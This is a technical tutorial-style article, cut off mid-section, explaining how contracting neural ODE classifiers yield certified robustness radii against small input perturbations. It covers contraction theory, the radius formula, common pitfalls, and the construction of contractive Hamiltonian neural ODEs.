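# Contracting neural ODE classifiers and the certified robustness radii derived from them

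## What a contracting neural ODE classifier is and what a certified radius promises

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that transforms its input by evolving it under a differential equation with trainable parameters. A neural ODE classifier turns an input, such as an image, into a starting point, follows the equation for a fixed time, and computes class scores from the endpoint. The equation is contracting if the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as a known decaying exponential. The trajectories of an image and a slightly altered copy therefore stay close, which limits how much their scores can differ. Comparing this limit with the winning class's lead over the runner-up gives the certified radius, a distance within which no alteration of the input changes the prediction.

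Researchers want such a distance because classifiers that do well on ordinary test data often fail on inputs that an adversary has changed by an amount too small to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, describes a recurring pattern in which a defence looks effective against the attacks of its day until stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it. A proven distance still holds against later attacks.

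### The three parts of the classifier

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, write the classifier as three equations. With $x$ for the input, $z$ for the state and $y$ for the vector of class scores, they are

$$z(0) = \phi(x) \quad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z(t), t), \quad 0 \le t \le T \quad \text{(differential equation)}$$

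$$y = \psi(z(T)) \quad \text{(readout)}$$

The encoder $\phi$ maps the input, such as the 784 pixel values of a handwritten digit, to a state of the dimension the equation uses. For images, it usually consists of one or more convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture. The vector field $f$ is a neural network that gives the velocity of the state at each point and time. The state keeps the same dimension from time 0 to time $T$, so a readout $\psi$, often a single linear layer, is needed to convert the final state into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. All three parts have trainable parameters. The function that takes $z(0)$ to $z(T)$ is called the flow map.

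Neural ODEs are closely related to ordinary deep networks. A computer follows the equation in steps of some length $h$, and the simplest rule, Euler's, is $z_{k+1} = z_k + h f(z_k, t_k)$. With $h = 1$, each step is a residual layer, a standard building block of image networks that adds a correction to its own input.

Changing the input changes the equation's starting state, and ordinary training does not prevent the original and altered states from separating as they evolve. A small gap $\delta$ between them evolves approximately as $d\delta/dt = J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$, the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the state. If $J$ stretches some direction, a gap in that direction grows exponentially for as long as the stretching lasts. For example, under the one-dimensional equation $dz/dt = 3z$ with $T = 1$, every gap grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

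Trajectories of a neural ODE provably never cross, but this alone gives no certified radius, because neighbouring trajectories can still move apart. Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that non-crossing gives neural ODEs some built-in robustness, since a perturbed trajectory stays between its neighbours. However, the trajectories of $dz/dt = 3z$ never cross either, and they separate exponentially. In more than one dimension, a trajectory can also go around its neighbours, so they do not confine it. A certified radius requires a bound on how much the ODE can stretch the distance between trajectories.

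### Margins, radii and certified accuracy

Unless another norm is stated, the size of a perturbation is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 can change a single pixel by half its range, or all 784 pixels of a digit image by about 0.018 each.

The Lipschitz constant of a function $F$ is the smallest number $\Lambda$ for which

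$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le \Lambda \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for every pair } x, x'.$$

In practice one rarely knows the smallest such number, but an upper bound is enough. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's "Lipschitz constant" refers to the score function behind the label. The label itself has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the boundary between two classes.

The margin of a prediction is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Scores of 3.1, 1.7 and 0.4 give a margin of 1.4. A perturbation must close that gap to change the prediction, and if the classifier's Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ is small, only a large perturbation can do so. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved that no perturbation smaller than the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\Lambda$ can change the prediction. A certified radius is any distance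 for which there is a proof that smaller perturbations leave the prediction unchanged.

The proof covers every perturbation within the radius, whereas a test covers only the perturbations that somebody tried. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, draws the same distinction between certification and empirical defences such as adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples but gains no formal guarantee. Experiments by Yan and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters. They trained a neural ODE on clean and noisy handwritten digits, then attacked digits that it classified correctly when unperturbed. An attack that takes one step along the gradient and can change each pixel by up to 0.3 left 71.5% of the predictions correct. A stronger attack on the same network, which takes repeated steps within the same limit, left 13.0% correct.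 An attack can also fail because the gradients it follows are misleading, even when a perturbation that would fool the network exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) raises this possibility for neural ODEs with stabilised dynamics.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The two bounds can be very far apart. For a network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that was about 40 times their estimate of the constant itself, so the radii from that bound were about 40 times smaller than the estimated constant would have allowed. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that a classifier is fragile, because the proof may simply be loose.

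A large radius does not mean that the prediction is right. If a classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9 by a wide margin, the certificate proves that it makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. The usual measure is certified accuracy at a radius $r$, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least $r$. At $r = 0$ it equals clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed test inputs, and it never rises as $r$ grows. A model that gives the same answer to every input has an infinite radius everywhere, but its certified accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10% at any radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that such constant functions become optimal when training requires extremely large radii.

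### Contraction, and why convergence is not enough

A differential equation contracts at rate $c > 0$ if any two of its trajectories $z$ and $\tilde z$ satisfy

$$\|\tilde z(t) - z(t)\| \le e^{-ct}\,\|\tilde z(0) - z(0)\| \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

The limiting case $c = 0$, in which gaps never widen but need not shrink, goes by the name non-expansive.

One can check contraction without solving the equation. The condition in Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, is an inequality on the vector field:

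$$(f(\tilde z) - f(z))^\top(\tilde z - z) \le -c\,\|\tilde z - z\|^2 \quad \text{for every pair of states.}$$

The left-hand side is half the rate of change of the squared gap, so the squared gap decays at least as fast as $e^{-2ct}$, and the gap at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$.

When $f$ is differentiable, an equivalent test uses its Jacobian. In the Euclidean case, the logarithmic norm of a matrix $J$ is the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$. It measures the fastest rate at which $J$ can lengthen a vector at a given instant, and unlike an ordinary norm it can be negative. It ignores the remaining part, $\tfrac12(J - J^\top)$, which only rotates vectors. If the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian is at most $-c$ at every state and time, the flow contracts at rate $c$. *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems* (Aminzare and Sontag, 2014) proves this from a lemma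 that also applies when the largest value of the logarithmic norm is positive, in which case the same exponential limits how fast gaps between trajectories can grow.

*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) gives a contraction rate of $\rho$ under a condition equivalent to requiring all eigenvalues of $J + J^\top$ to lie below $-\rho$. The condition as printed guarantees only $\rho/2$, half the stated rate, so a radius computed from $\rho$ would be too large.

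Contraction is a stronger property than convergence to an equilibrium, and for a classifier the difference decides everything. Take the system

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = -z_1 + 10 z_2, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = -2 z_2.$$

Its matrix has eigenvalues $-1$ and $-2$, so every trajectory converges to the origin. Because the system is linear, the gap between two trajectories obeys the same equations as the trajectories do. A gap that starts with length 1 in the second coordinate has components $10(e^{-t} - e^{-2t})$ and $e^{-2t}$ at time $t$. Its length rises to 2.51 at $t = 0.69$, is still 2.33 at $t = 1$, and does not return to 1 until about $t = 2.2$. If a classifier reads out this system at $T = 1$, the perturbation has more than doubled by then, even though all trajectories converge to the same point.

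The eigenvalues determine how gaps behave in the long run, but their initial behavior depends on the symmetric part, which has 5 off the diagonal and a largest eigenvalue of $+3.52$. Replacing the 10 with a 1 leaves the system's eigenvalues at $-1$ and $-2$ but lowers the logarithmic norm to $-0.79$, so every gap shrinks to at most 45% of its initial length by $T = 1$. Zakwan and colleagues object more generally to neural ODEs designed only for asymptotic stability, because the perturbed state eventually converges but the distance can be arbitrarily large at the finite time when a classifier stops.

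Some definitions of contraction allow gaps to grow at first. The 2022 paper by Zakwan and colleagues defines an equation as contractive if gaps stay below $C e^{-\rho t}$ times their initial length for some constant $C$, which may exceed 1. The system with the 10 meets this definition with $\rho = 1$ and $C$ about 10, which gives a bound of 3.7 on the growth factor at $T = 1$. This bound is valid, but it does not show that perturbations shrink. The 2025 paper sets $C = 1$, as in the definition above.

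The overshoot can also be understood geometrically. Aminzare and Sontag show that every linear system whose eigenvalues all have negative real part contracts in some weighted Euclidean norm, which gives some combinations of coordinates more weight than others. Whether a system contracts therefore depends on the norm. Changing the norm does not remove the overshoot from a radius in ordinary Euclidean distance, because converting the distances back introduces a constant factor, which is again an overshoot $C$.

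### A short history

The mathematics of contraction is much older than its application to neural ODE classifiers. Aminzare and Sontag trace it to work by D. C. Lewis in the 1940s and to Germund Dahlquist's 1958 thesis, which used logarithmic norms to study both differential equations and the numerical schemes that solve them. Davydov and Bullo (2024) credit the term "contraction analysis" to Lohmiller and Slotine, whose 1998 paper brought the idea to control engineers, who wanted to know whether a system's behavior eventually stops depending on its initial state.

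In 2018, *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues) replaced a network's fixed sequence of layers with a trainable derivative and used a standard equation solver to compute the output. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama separately published their margin certificate for discrete networks the same year. In 2022 Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate introduced the contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE, or CH-NODE, whose form is based on the physics of systems that lose energy. It contracts by construction when the damping is strong enough. They proved that its final state is less sensitive than its initial state to small changes, but on handwritten digits they measured robustness as accuracy under random noise and reported no certified radii. *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) gives a parameterisation of contracting neural ODEs for two non-Euclidean norms, one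 that sums the absolute changes and one that takes the largest one.

### The steps from a contracting flow to certified accuracy

1. Make the flow contract. The logarithmic norm has to stay at or below $-c$ at every state the equation can reach, and a penalty that enforces this only at the training points does not prove it elsewhere.
2. Bound the encoder and the readout. Lipschitz constants of successive parts multiply, so a flow that halves every gap achieves little behind an encoder that can stretch gaps fiftyfold.
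3. Solve the equation soundly. The theorem concerns the exact solution, while the deployed classifier is a sequence of solver steps, and these can fail to contract if $h$ is too large.
4. Train for margin. A flow that draws a perturbed 4 towards the original also draws the 4s towards the 9s, so a higher contraction rate lowers $\Lambda$ and tends to shrink the margins with it. The radius depends on the ratio.
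5. Report certified accuracy at stated radii, next to clean accuracy.

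## How to compute a certified radius from a contraction rate

The product of the Lipschitz bounds of the encoder, the flow and the readout limits how much a score gap can shrink per unit of perturbation. The certified radius is the gap divided by this product.

### The bound on the flow map

Let $z(t)$ and $\tilde z(t)$ be the trajectories of an image and an altered copy, and let $\delta = \tilde z - z$ be the gap between them. The difference in their velocities equals $\bar J\delta$, where $\bar J$ is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from $z$ to $\tilde z$. Suppose the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian is at most $-c$ at every point of that line. The average then obeys the same limit, because the logarithmic norm is a convex function. Hence $\delta^\top \bar J\delta \le -c\|\delta\|^2$, which is the contraction inequality for the vector field, and integrating from 0 to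 $T$ gives

$$\|\delta(T)\| \le e^{-cT}\,\|\delta(0)\|.$$

The flow map therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $e^{-cT}$. For the CH-NODE, Zakwan and colleagues proved in 2022 that the derivative of the final state with respect to the initial state has norm at most $e^{-\rho T/2}$, where $\rho$ depends on the damping and the trained weights. This gives $c = \rho/2$.

The weights of a neural ODE often change with time, and the contraction rate changes with them. If the logarithmic norm at time $t$ is at most $-c(t)$, the exponent becomes $-\int_0^T c(t)\,dt$. Suppose a flow contracts at rate 1.5 for one time unit and then expands at rate 0.5 for another. The integral is 1, so the distance between any two trajectories ends at no more than $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of its initial value. Using the worst rate for the whole interval also gives a valid bound, but the factor is then $e$, more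 than seven times as large.

The same bound holds when $c$ is negative, so a flow that expands a little still yields a radius. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) writes the flow's constant as $e^{\delta_\star T}$, where $\delta_\star$ is an upper limit on the logarithmic norm, and aims for a positive but moderate $\delta_\star$. If $\delta_\star$ is not controlled, the constant can be very large. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) reports a network with $\delta_\star \approx 4.65$ and $T = 1$, for which the flow's bound is 104.6.

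The bound can also be loose in a contracting flow, because it applies the slowest rate of shrinkage to every direction. *Polynomial normal forms for ODEs near a center-saddle equilibrium point* (2024) pairs the logarithmic norm with a "logarithmic minimum", which limits how fast gaps can shrink. In the Euclidean norm, the logarithmic minimum is the smallest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part. If the eigenvalues of the symmetric part lie between $-3$ and $-0.5$ everywhere, then over $T = 2$ a gap shrinks to between 0.25% and 37% of its original length. The certificate has to use 37%, even for a perturbation that shrinks to nearly 0.25%.

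### From the flow map to the radius

Let $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}$ be the encoder's Lipschitz constant, so that $\|\delta(0)\| \le \Lambda_{\text{enc}}\|\tilde x - x\|$. With a linear readout, class $j$ has the score $y_j = w_j^\top z(T) + b_j$. Let $k$ be the predicted class and $g_j = y_k - y_j$ its lead over a rival $j$. The perturbation changes this lead by $(w_k - w_j)^\top\delta(T)$, and the size of that change is at most

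$$\|w_k - w_j\| \cdot e^{-cT} \cdot \Lambda_{\text{enc}} \cdot \|\tilde x - x\|.$$

The prediction can change only if the loss reaches $g_j$ for some rival. Every perturbation smaller than

$$r = \min_{j \ne k} \frac{g_j}{\|w_k - w_j\|\,\Lambda_{\text{enc}}\,e^{-cT}}$$

therefore leaves it unchanged.

Tsuzuku and colleagues divide the margin by $\sqrt2\Lambda$, using one constant $\Lambda$ for the whole vector of scores. Here $\Lambda = \|W\|\,\Lambda_{\text{enc}}\,e^{-cT}$, where the rows of $W$ are the vectors $w_j$ and $\|W\|$ is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. This radius is never larger than the pairwise one, because $\|w_k - w_j\|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt2\,\|W\|$. The two are equal only if the readout is most sensitive in the direction that separates $k$ from its closest rival.

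Suppose a classifier labels a digit as a 4, and the score for 4 leads the score for 9 by 0.9. Let $\Lambda_{\text{enc}} = 1$, $c = 0.5$, $T = 2$ and $\|w_4 - w_9\| = 4$. The flow contributes a factor of $e^{-cT} = e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, so the lead falls by at most $4 \times 0.368 \approx 1.47$ per unit of perturbation, and the pairwise formula gives a radius of $0.9/1.47 \approx 0.61$. If $\|W\| = 3.5$, the $\sqrt2$ formula gives $0.9/(1.414 \times 3.5 \times 0.368) \approx 0.49$. The pairwise radius is about 24% larger for the same classifier and image.

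The minimum must include all rival classes, because a class other than the runner-up can determine the radius. If the 7 trails the 4 by 1.0 but $\|w_4 - w_7\| = 4.8$, its quotient is 0.57, which is smaller than the 9's 0.61, so the certified radius is 0.57. Ten classes have only 45 distances between rows of the readout, and one can compute them once after training. Each image then requires one pass through the classifier and nine divisions.

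When the readout is not linear, an upper bound on the gradient of $y_k - y_j$ replaces $\|w_k - w_j\|$. Brau and colleagues connect this form to a theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko, which divides the gap by the largest gradient of the score difference. Many classifiers, including the CH-NODE on handwritten digits, end in a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the classes, so one can compute the gaps from the linear scores before it.

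Replacing the contracting flow in the example with one whose bound is 104.6 would reduce the radius from 0.61 to 0.002. With $c = 0$, the flow contributes a factor of 1 and the radius is 0.225. These comparisons assume fixed scores, but in a trained model the scores change with $c$. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) works in the limiting case $c = 0$. It composes non-expansive steps of differential equations into residual networks with Lipschitz constant 1, and cites the margin inequality as motivation.

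### The encoder's constant

A convolutional encoder is a linear map followed by an activation function. Common activations such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, do not increase distances, so $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}$ is at most the largest singular value of the linear map. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate that value, repeatedly applies the map and its transpose to a vector and measures how much the vector grows. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}$ that is too small and a radius that is too large.

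A safe alternative is to bound a matrix's largest singular value by the square root of its largest absolute row sum times its largest absolute column sum. For a convolution, both sums follow directly from the filter entries. Zakwan and colleagues used such bounds in 2025 to encourage contraction in convolutional neural ODEs, and the same sums work for an encoder. If an encoder applies 16 filters to a greyscale image and the absolute entries of each filter sum to 1, the row sums are at most 1 and the column sums at most 16, so $\Lambda_{\text{enc}} \le 4$. A flow with $cT \approx 1.39$ would cancel this factor. In the worked example, where $cT = 1$, such an encoder would lower the radius from 0.61 to 0.15.

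### Contraction in a weighted norm

Some constructions prove contraction in a weighted norm $\|v\|_P = \sqrt{v^\top P v}$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The weighted gap shrinks by $e^{-cT}$, but a Euclidean radius requires a conversion at each end. The weighted length of the initial gap can be as much as $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(P)}$ times its Euclidean length, and converting the final gap back can cost a factor of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(P)}$. Together they give

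$$\|\delta(T)\| \le \sqrt{\kappa}\; e^{-cT}\,\|\delta(0)\|, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(P)}{\lambda_{\min}(P)}.$$

The ratio $\kappa$ is the condition number of $P$. If $\kappa = 100$, the bound starts at 10 and falls below 1 only when $cT$ exceeds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. At $cT = 1$, as in the worked example, the certified radius would be 0.061 instead of 0.61.

The factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$ can be seen in the system $dz_1/dt = -z_1 + 10z_2$, $dz_2/dt = -2z_2$, where gaps between trajectories can grow before they decay. If the second coordinate is measured in units ten times smaller, the 10 becomes a 1 and the system contracts at rate 0.79. The matching weight matrix has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, so $\kappa = 100$, $\sqrt{\kappa} = 10$, and the bound on Euclidean growth is $10\,e^{-0.79T}$. At $T = 1$ the bound is 4.5, while the largest actual growth factor is 2.4. The bound drops below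 1 at about $T = 2.9$, and the actual factor does so at about $T = 2.2$.

Measuring the state in the weighted norm and converting only at the encoder and the readout often avoids part of the loss. The encoder's constant then bounds the weighted distance between states in terms of the Euclidean distance between images, and $\|P^{-1/2}(w_k - w_j)\|$ replaces $\|w_k - w_j\|$ at the readout. If the encoder in the two-dimensional example maps the image only into $z_1$, which has weight 1, the factor of 10 disappears. At worst, the radius equals the one from the bound with $\sqrt\kappa$.

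### Models in which the image drives the equation

The image can enter the equation at every moment instead of setting the initial state through an encoder. External stimuli enter this way in the firing-rate networks that Bullo and colleagues describe, which model circuits of neurons. A classifier of this kind has the form $dz/dt = f(z, x, t)$ and can start every image from the same state. The initial gap between two trajectories is then zero, but the difference between their images keeps pushing the trajectories apart.

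Let $\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$ in the image, with the state held fixed. Contraction closes the gap at rate $c$ while the perturbation widens it by at most $\ell\|\tilde x - x\|$ per unit of time:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\| \le -c\,\|\delta\| + \ell\,\|\tilde x - x\|.$$

Starting from $\delta(0) = 0$, this integrates to

$$\|\delta(T)\| \le \frac{\ell}{c}\left(1 - e^{-cT}\right)\|\tilde x - x\|.$$

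The factor $(\ell/c)(1 - e^{-cT})$ replaces $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}e^{-cT}$ in the radius. With $\ell = 1$ and the worked example's other values, the factor is 1.26 and the radius is 0.18. A longer integration now reduces the radius, because the factor rises with $T$ towards $\ell/c = 2$, where the radius would be 0.11. This limit agrees with Bullo and colleagues' result that if the equation is Lipschitz in a parameter with constant $\ell$, its equilibrium is Lipschitz in that parameter with constant at most $\ell/c$.

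Speeding up the dynamics by doubling the whole vector field doubles $c$. In a model that encodes the image in its initial state, this squares the factor $e^{-cT}$. In an image-driven model, $\ell$ doubles as well, so $\ell/c$ stays the same and the bound only approaches its limit faster. If the image both sets the initial state and drives the equation, the two contributions add up to $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}e^{-cT} + (\ell/c)(1 - e^{-cT})$.

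### What invalidates the radius

Apart from a numerical solver with too large a step, three errors can make the radius invalid.

The encoder may have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, attention, the central operation of transformers, has an unbounded derivative, and the gain of layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its own spread, diverges as the spread approaches zero. With such an encoder, no contraction rate gives a global radius, because a finite exponential cannot offset an unbounded factor. A convolutional encoder has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant still has to be computed. The 2022 theorem on the CH-NODE covers only the path from the initial state to the final state, and Zakwan and colleagues give no constant for the convolutional layer that precedes it in their digit classifier. Their statement that the input-output sensitivity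 is below 1 therefore does not apply to pixels.

Checking contraction only near the training trajectories is a subtler error. The 2025 method of Zakwan and colleagues penalises violations of the contraction condition at the states that training images visit, and they acknowledge that this is weaker than contraction everywhere. For example, under $dz/dt = -z + 4z^3$, a trajectory that starts at 0 stays there, and the derivative of the field at 0 is $-1$. Checking only this trajectory gives a contraction rate of 1, which, if it held everywhere, would shrink every gap to 37% of its initial size by $T = 1$. But a perturbed state that starts at 0.6 moves away from 0 and reaches infinity before $t = 0.6$.

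Deriving the flow bound requires the logarithmic norm to stay below $-c$ along the whole line between the two states. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) computes a system's expansion or contraction rate from the Jacobian only on convex sets, which contain the line between any two of their points. This suggests a way to make a local check rigorous. Suppose the logarithmic norm is at most $-c$ at every state within a distance $R$ of the clean trajectory, at all times up to $T$. A trajectory that starts inside this tube cannot leave it, because its distance from the clean trajectory keeps shrinking. The certified radius is then the smaller of $r$ and $R/\Lambda_{\text{enc}}$. In the cubic example, a tube with $R = 0.2$ has a rate of at least 0.52. A penalty applied only at the sampled states corresponds to $R = 0$.

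A finite number of checks can cover a region only if they account for the space between them. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) evaluates a contraction condition on a grid and subtracts the most it can worsen between grid points, which is a Lipschitz constant times the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest grid point. It also rounds every operation in the unfavourable direction. On its benchmark, with 4,001 points per axis, the condition still holds with a margin of 0.0386. A grid that fine has 16 million points in two dimensions and 64 billion in three, so a grid is infeasible for an image classifier with hundreds of state dimensions.

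For simple vector fields, algebra can replace the grid. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) considers equations of the form $dz/dt = \sigma(Az + b)$, whose Jacobian is $DA$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the slopes of the activation function $\sigma$. The method finds the largest logarithmic norm of $DA$ over all slopes that the activation allows. These slopes cover every possible state, so the result holds for every trajectory, including those far from every training image.

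The remaining error is to combine constants from different norms. A flow built as in *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* never increases distances in the sum norm or the maximum norm, but it can still increase Euclidean distances. If it copies one coordinate into 783 others, a change in that coordinate keeps the same maximum norm, but its Euclidean norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Using the maximum-norm constant in the Euclidean formula could therefore overstate the radius by a factor of 28.

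The calculation should use one norm throughout. For perturbations in the maximum norm, the constants for the encoder and the flow must also be in the maximum norm, and the pairwise formula uses the sum of the absolute entries of $w_k - w_j$. In the formula with a single constant, 2 replaces $\sqrt2$. The resulting radius is also valid for Euclidean perturbations of the same size, because no entry of a vector exceeds its Euclidean length. Converting a Euclidean radius to a maximum-norm radius requires dividing by the square root of the number of pixels, so the Euclidean radius of 0.61 for a digit image becomes 0.022 per pixel.

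### The same certificate for stacked contractive layers

This certificate also works for discrete networks. If each of $D$ layers shrinks distances to at most a fraction $\lambda < 1$, together they shrink distances to at most a fraction $\lambda^D$, which replaces $e^{-cT}$. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, May 2026) uses such networks to test verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's prediction stays constant in a given region. Most verifier benchmarks lack known answers, and when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerances, the field's annual competition decides by majority vote.

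The contractive test networks consist of an optional front end with constant $L_{\text{front}}$ followed by $D$ contractive convolutional blocks, with all constants in the maximum norm. The paper also derives the condition for an ordinary linear readout. The prediction is constant for all perturbations up to $\varepsilon$ if every rival satisfies

$$g_j > \|w_k - w_j\|_1\, L_{\text{front}}\, \lambda^D\, \varepsilon,$$

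which is the pairwise certificate in the maximum norm. Troxell and colleagues can make the proof harder by changing the depth, the contraction factor or the slack in this inequality, and they know the correct answer in each case.

Five verifiers were tested on 225 networks of nine kinds, including 50 contractive networks. All five proved every contractive network robust, with average times between 2 and 232 seconds. They did not all completely solve any other kind. For example, on the 14 networks that pair units so that at least one of each pair is always active, individual verifiers solved anywhere from none to all 14. The results on contractive networks support the derivation, since the verifiers reach the same answer without using the contraction factor. They do not show how large the radii of a useful classifier are, because these networks fix the scores of all wrong classes at zero and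 their builders choose the margin by hand.

Some verifiers also failed on another kind of network when the tested perturbation was 99.9% of the exact robustness radius. They reported false changes of prediction, mostly because of numerical tolerances. Rounding can also push a computed radius above its true value, so software that reports a radius should round Lipschitz constants up and score gaps down.

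## How to build a contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE

In a CH-NODE, the state moves over an energy landscape. One term carries it along lines of equal energy, and a damping term pulls it downhill. If the landscape curves upwards in every direction and the damping is strong enough relative to the first term, any two trajectories approach each other.

### Hamiltonian dynamics with damping

In physics, the Hamiltonian $H$ of a system gives its energy in each state, and the equations of motion follow from the gradient of $H$. With damping, they take the form

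$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (J - R)\,\nabla H(z).$$

The matrix $J$ is skew-symmetric ($J^\top = -J$), so $J\nabla H$ is perpendicular to $\nabla H$ and this part of the motion conserves energy. The matrix $R$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and it removes energy at the rate $\nabla H^\top R\,\nabla H$. For example, if $H = \tfrac12(z_1^2 + z_2^2)$, $J$ alone moves the state around a circle, and adding $R$ turns the circle into an inward spiral.

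A system can lose energy without being contractive. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) builds neural ODEs of this form with an extra term for external inputs, and points out that the energy balance holds even when $H$ is not convex. Such an $H$ can have two minima. For example, $dz/dt = z - z^3$ loses energy throughout, but trajectories that start at $0.1$ and $-0.1$ end near $1$ and $-1$, so the gap between them grows tenfold.

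The gap between two trajectories can grow for a while even when $H$ has a single valley. For example, $H = \tfrac12(z_1^2 + 9z_2^2)$ is nine times as curved along $z_2$ as along $z_1$. With a $J$ that turns the state at unit strength and weak damping $R = 0.1\,I$, a gap of length 1 along $z_2$ grows to 2.36 by $t = 0.47$, even though its energy falls from 4.5 to 2.8. The gap grows because $J$ turns it towards the $z_1$ direction, where the same energy corresponds to a longer distance. A contracting design therefore has to limit the differences in curvature, the strength of $J$, or both, relative to the damping.

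### The CH-NODE equation

Zakwan and colleagues use the simplest damping matrix, $R = \gamma I$, which acts equally in all directions, and the Hamiltonian

$$H(z,t) = \sum_i \tilde\sigma\big((K z + b)_i\big) + \tfrac12\, z^\top (Q^\top Q + \kappa I)\, z.$$

Here $\tilde\sigma$ is a function whose derivative is the activation function $\sigma$. Taking the gradient gives the CH-NODE:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (J - \gamma I)\Big(K^\top \sigma(Kz + b) + (Q^\top Q + \kappa I)\,z\Big).$$

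The matrices $K$ and $Q$ and the vector $b$ are trainable and can change with time, while $J$ and $\kappa$ are fixed in advance. The 2022 paper uses the symbol $L$ instead of $Q$.

Most of what the model learns is in $K$ and $b$. They form an ordinary network layer inside the equation, and $K^\top$ multiplies that layer's output. If $\sigma$ is tanh, $\tilde\sigma(u)$ is $\log\cosh u$, which is close to $u^2/2$ near zero and grows like $|u|$ far from it. Each row of $K$ therefore adds a valley with a rounded floor and almost straight sides. Training sets each valley's direction and steepness through $K$ and its position through $b$.

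The straight sides have almost no curvature, so two states on the same side slide down together without getting closer. The constant $\kappa > 0$ prevents this by adding a shallow bowl with the same curvature in every direction. The matrix $Q$ adds a second bowl whose shape is learned in training. This second bowl strengthens the guarantee only if it curves upwards in every direction, but ordinary training doesn't prevent the smallest eigenvalue of $Q^\top Q$ from falling to zero. If that eigenvalue is zero, $Q$ raises the highest curvature but leaves the lowest at $\kappa$, which makes contraction harder to prove.

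With $J = 0$ the state moves straight downhill, so trajectories cannot circulate. $J$ adds circulation, which allows more kinds of transformation. A common choice pairs the coordinates as positions and momenta, with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ -I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For this matrix, the largest eigenvalue of $JJ^\top$, written $\lambda_J$ below, equals 1. The damping coefficient $\gamma$ must be large enough to offset any stretching $J$ causes.

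Other choices of the matrix in front of the gradient give older networks. With $Q = 0$, $\kappa = 0$ and a skew-symmetric matrix without damping, the equation becomes the Hamiltonian deep neural network (H-DNN). Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues developed this network as a classifier in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-Vanishing Gradients by Design* (2023). If the matrix is instead the inverse of $K^\top$, the equation reduces to $dz/dt = \sigma(Kz + b)$, and an Euler step becomes a residual layer. The 2022 paper prints the inverse of $K$ here, which gives a residual layer only when $K$ is symmetric.

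When the weights change with time, $H$ changes too, which can add energy. The 2022 paper's formula for energy loss omits this effect. The contraction guarantee still holds, because its proof uses only the curvature of $H$ at each moment.

### Bounds on the curvature

The Hessian of $H$, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes the curvature:

$$M = K^\top D K + Q^\top Q + \kappa I.$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation function at the current state. These slopes lie between 0 and some bound $S$, which is 1 for tanh. Setting every slope to zero gives the lowest possible curvature, and setting every slope to $S$ gives an upper limit. All eigenvalues of $M$ therefore lie between

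$$c_1 = \min_t \lambda_{\min}(Q^\top Q) + \kappa$$

and

$$c_2 = \max_t\big[\lambda_{\max}(Q^\top Q) + S\,\lambda_{\max}(K^\top K)\big] + \kappa.$$

These bounds hold at every state and depend only on the weights. If each layer has its own weights, the minimum and maximum are over all layers. The largest eigenvalue of $K^\top K$ is the square of $\|K\|$, the largest singular value of $K$. Power iteration can underestimate $\|K\|$, and for moderate dimensions a full singular value decomposition avoids this.

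Two further quantities describe the range from $c_1$ to $c_2$:

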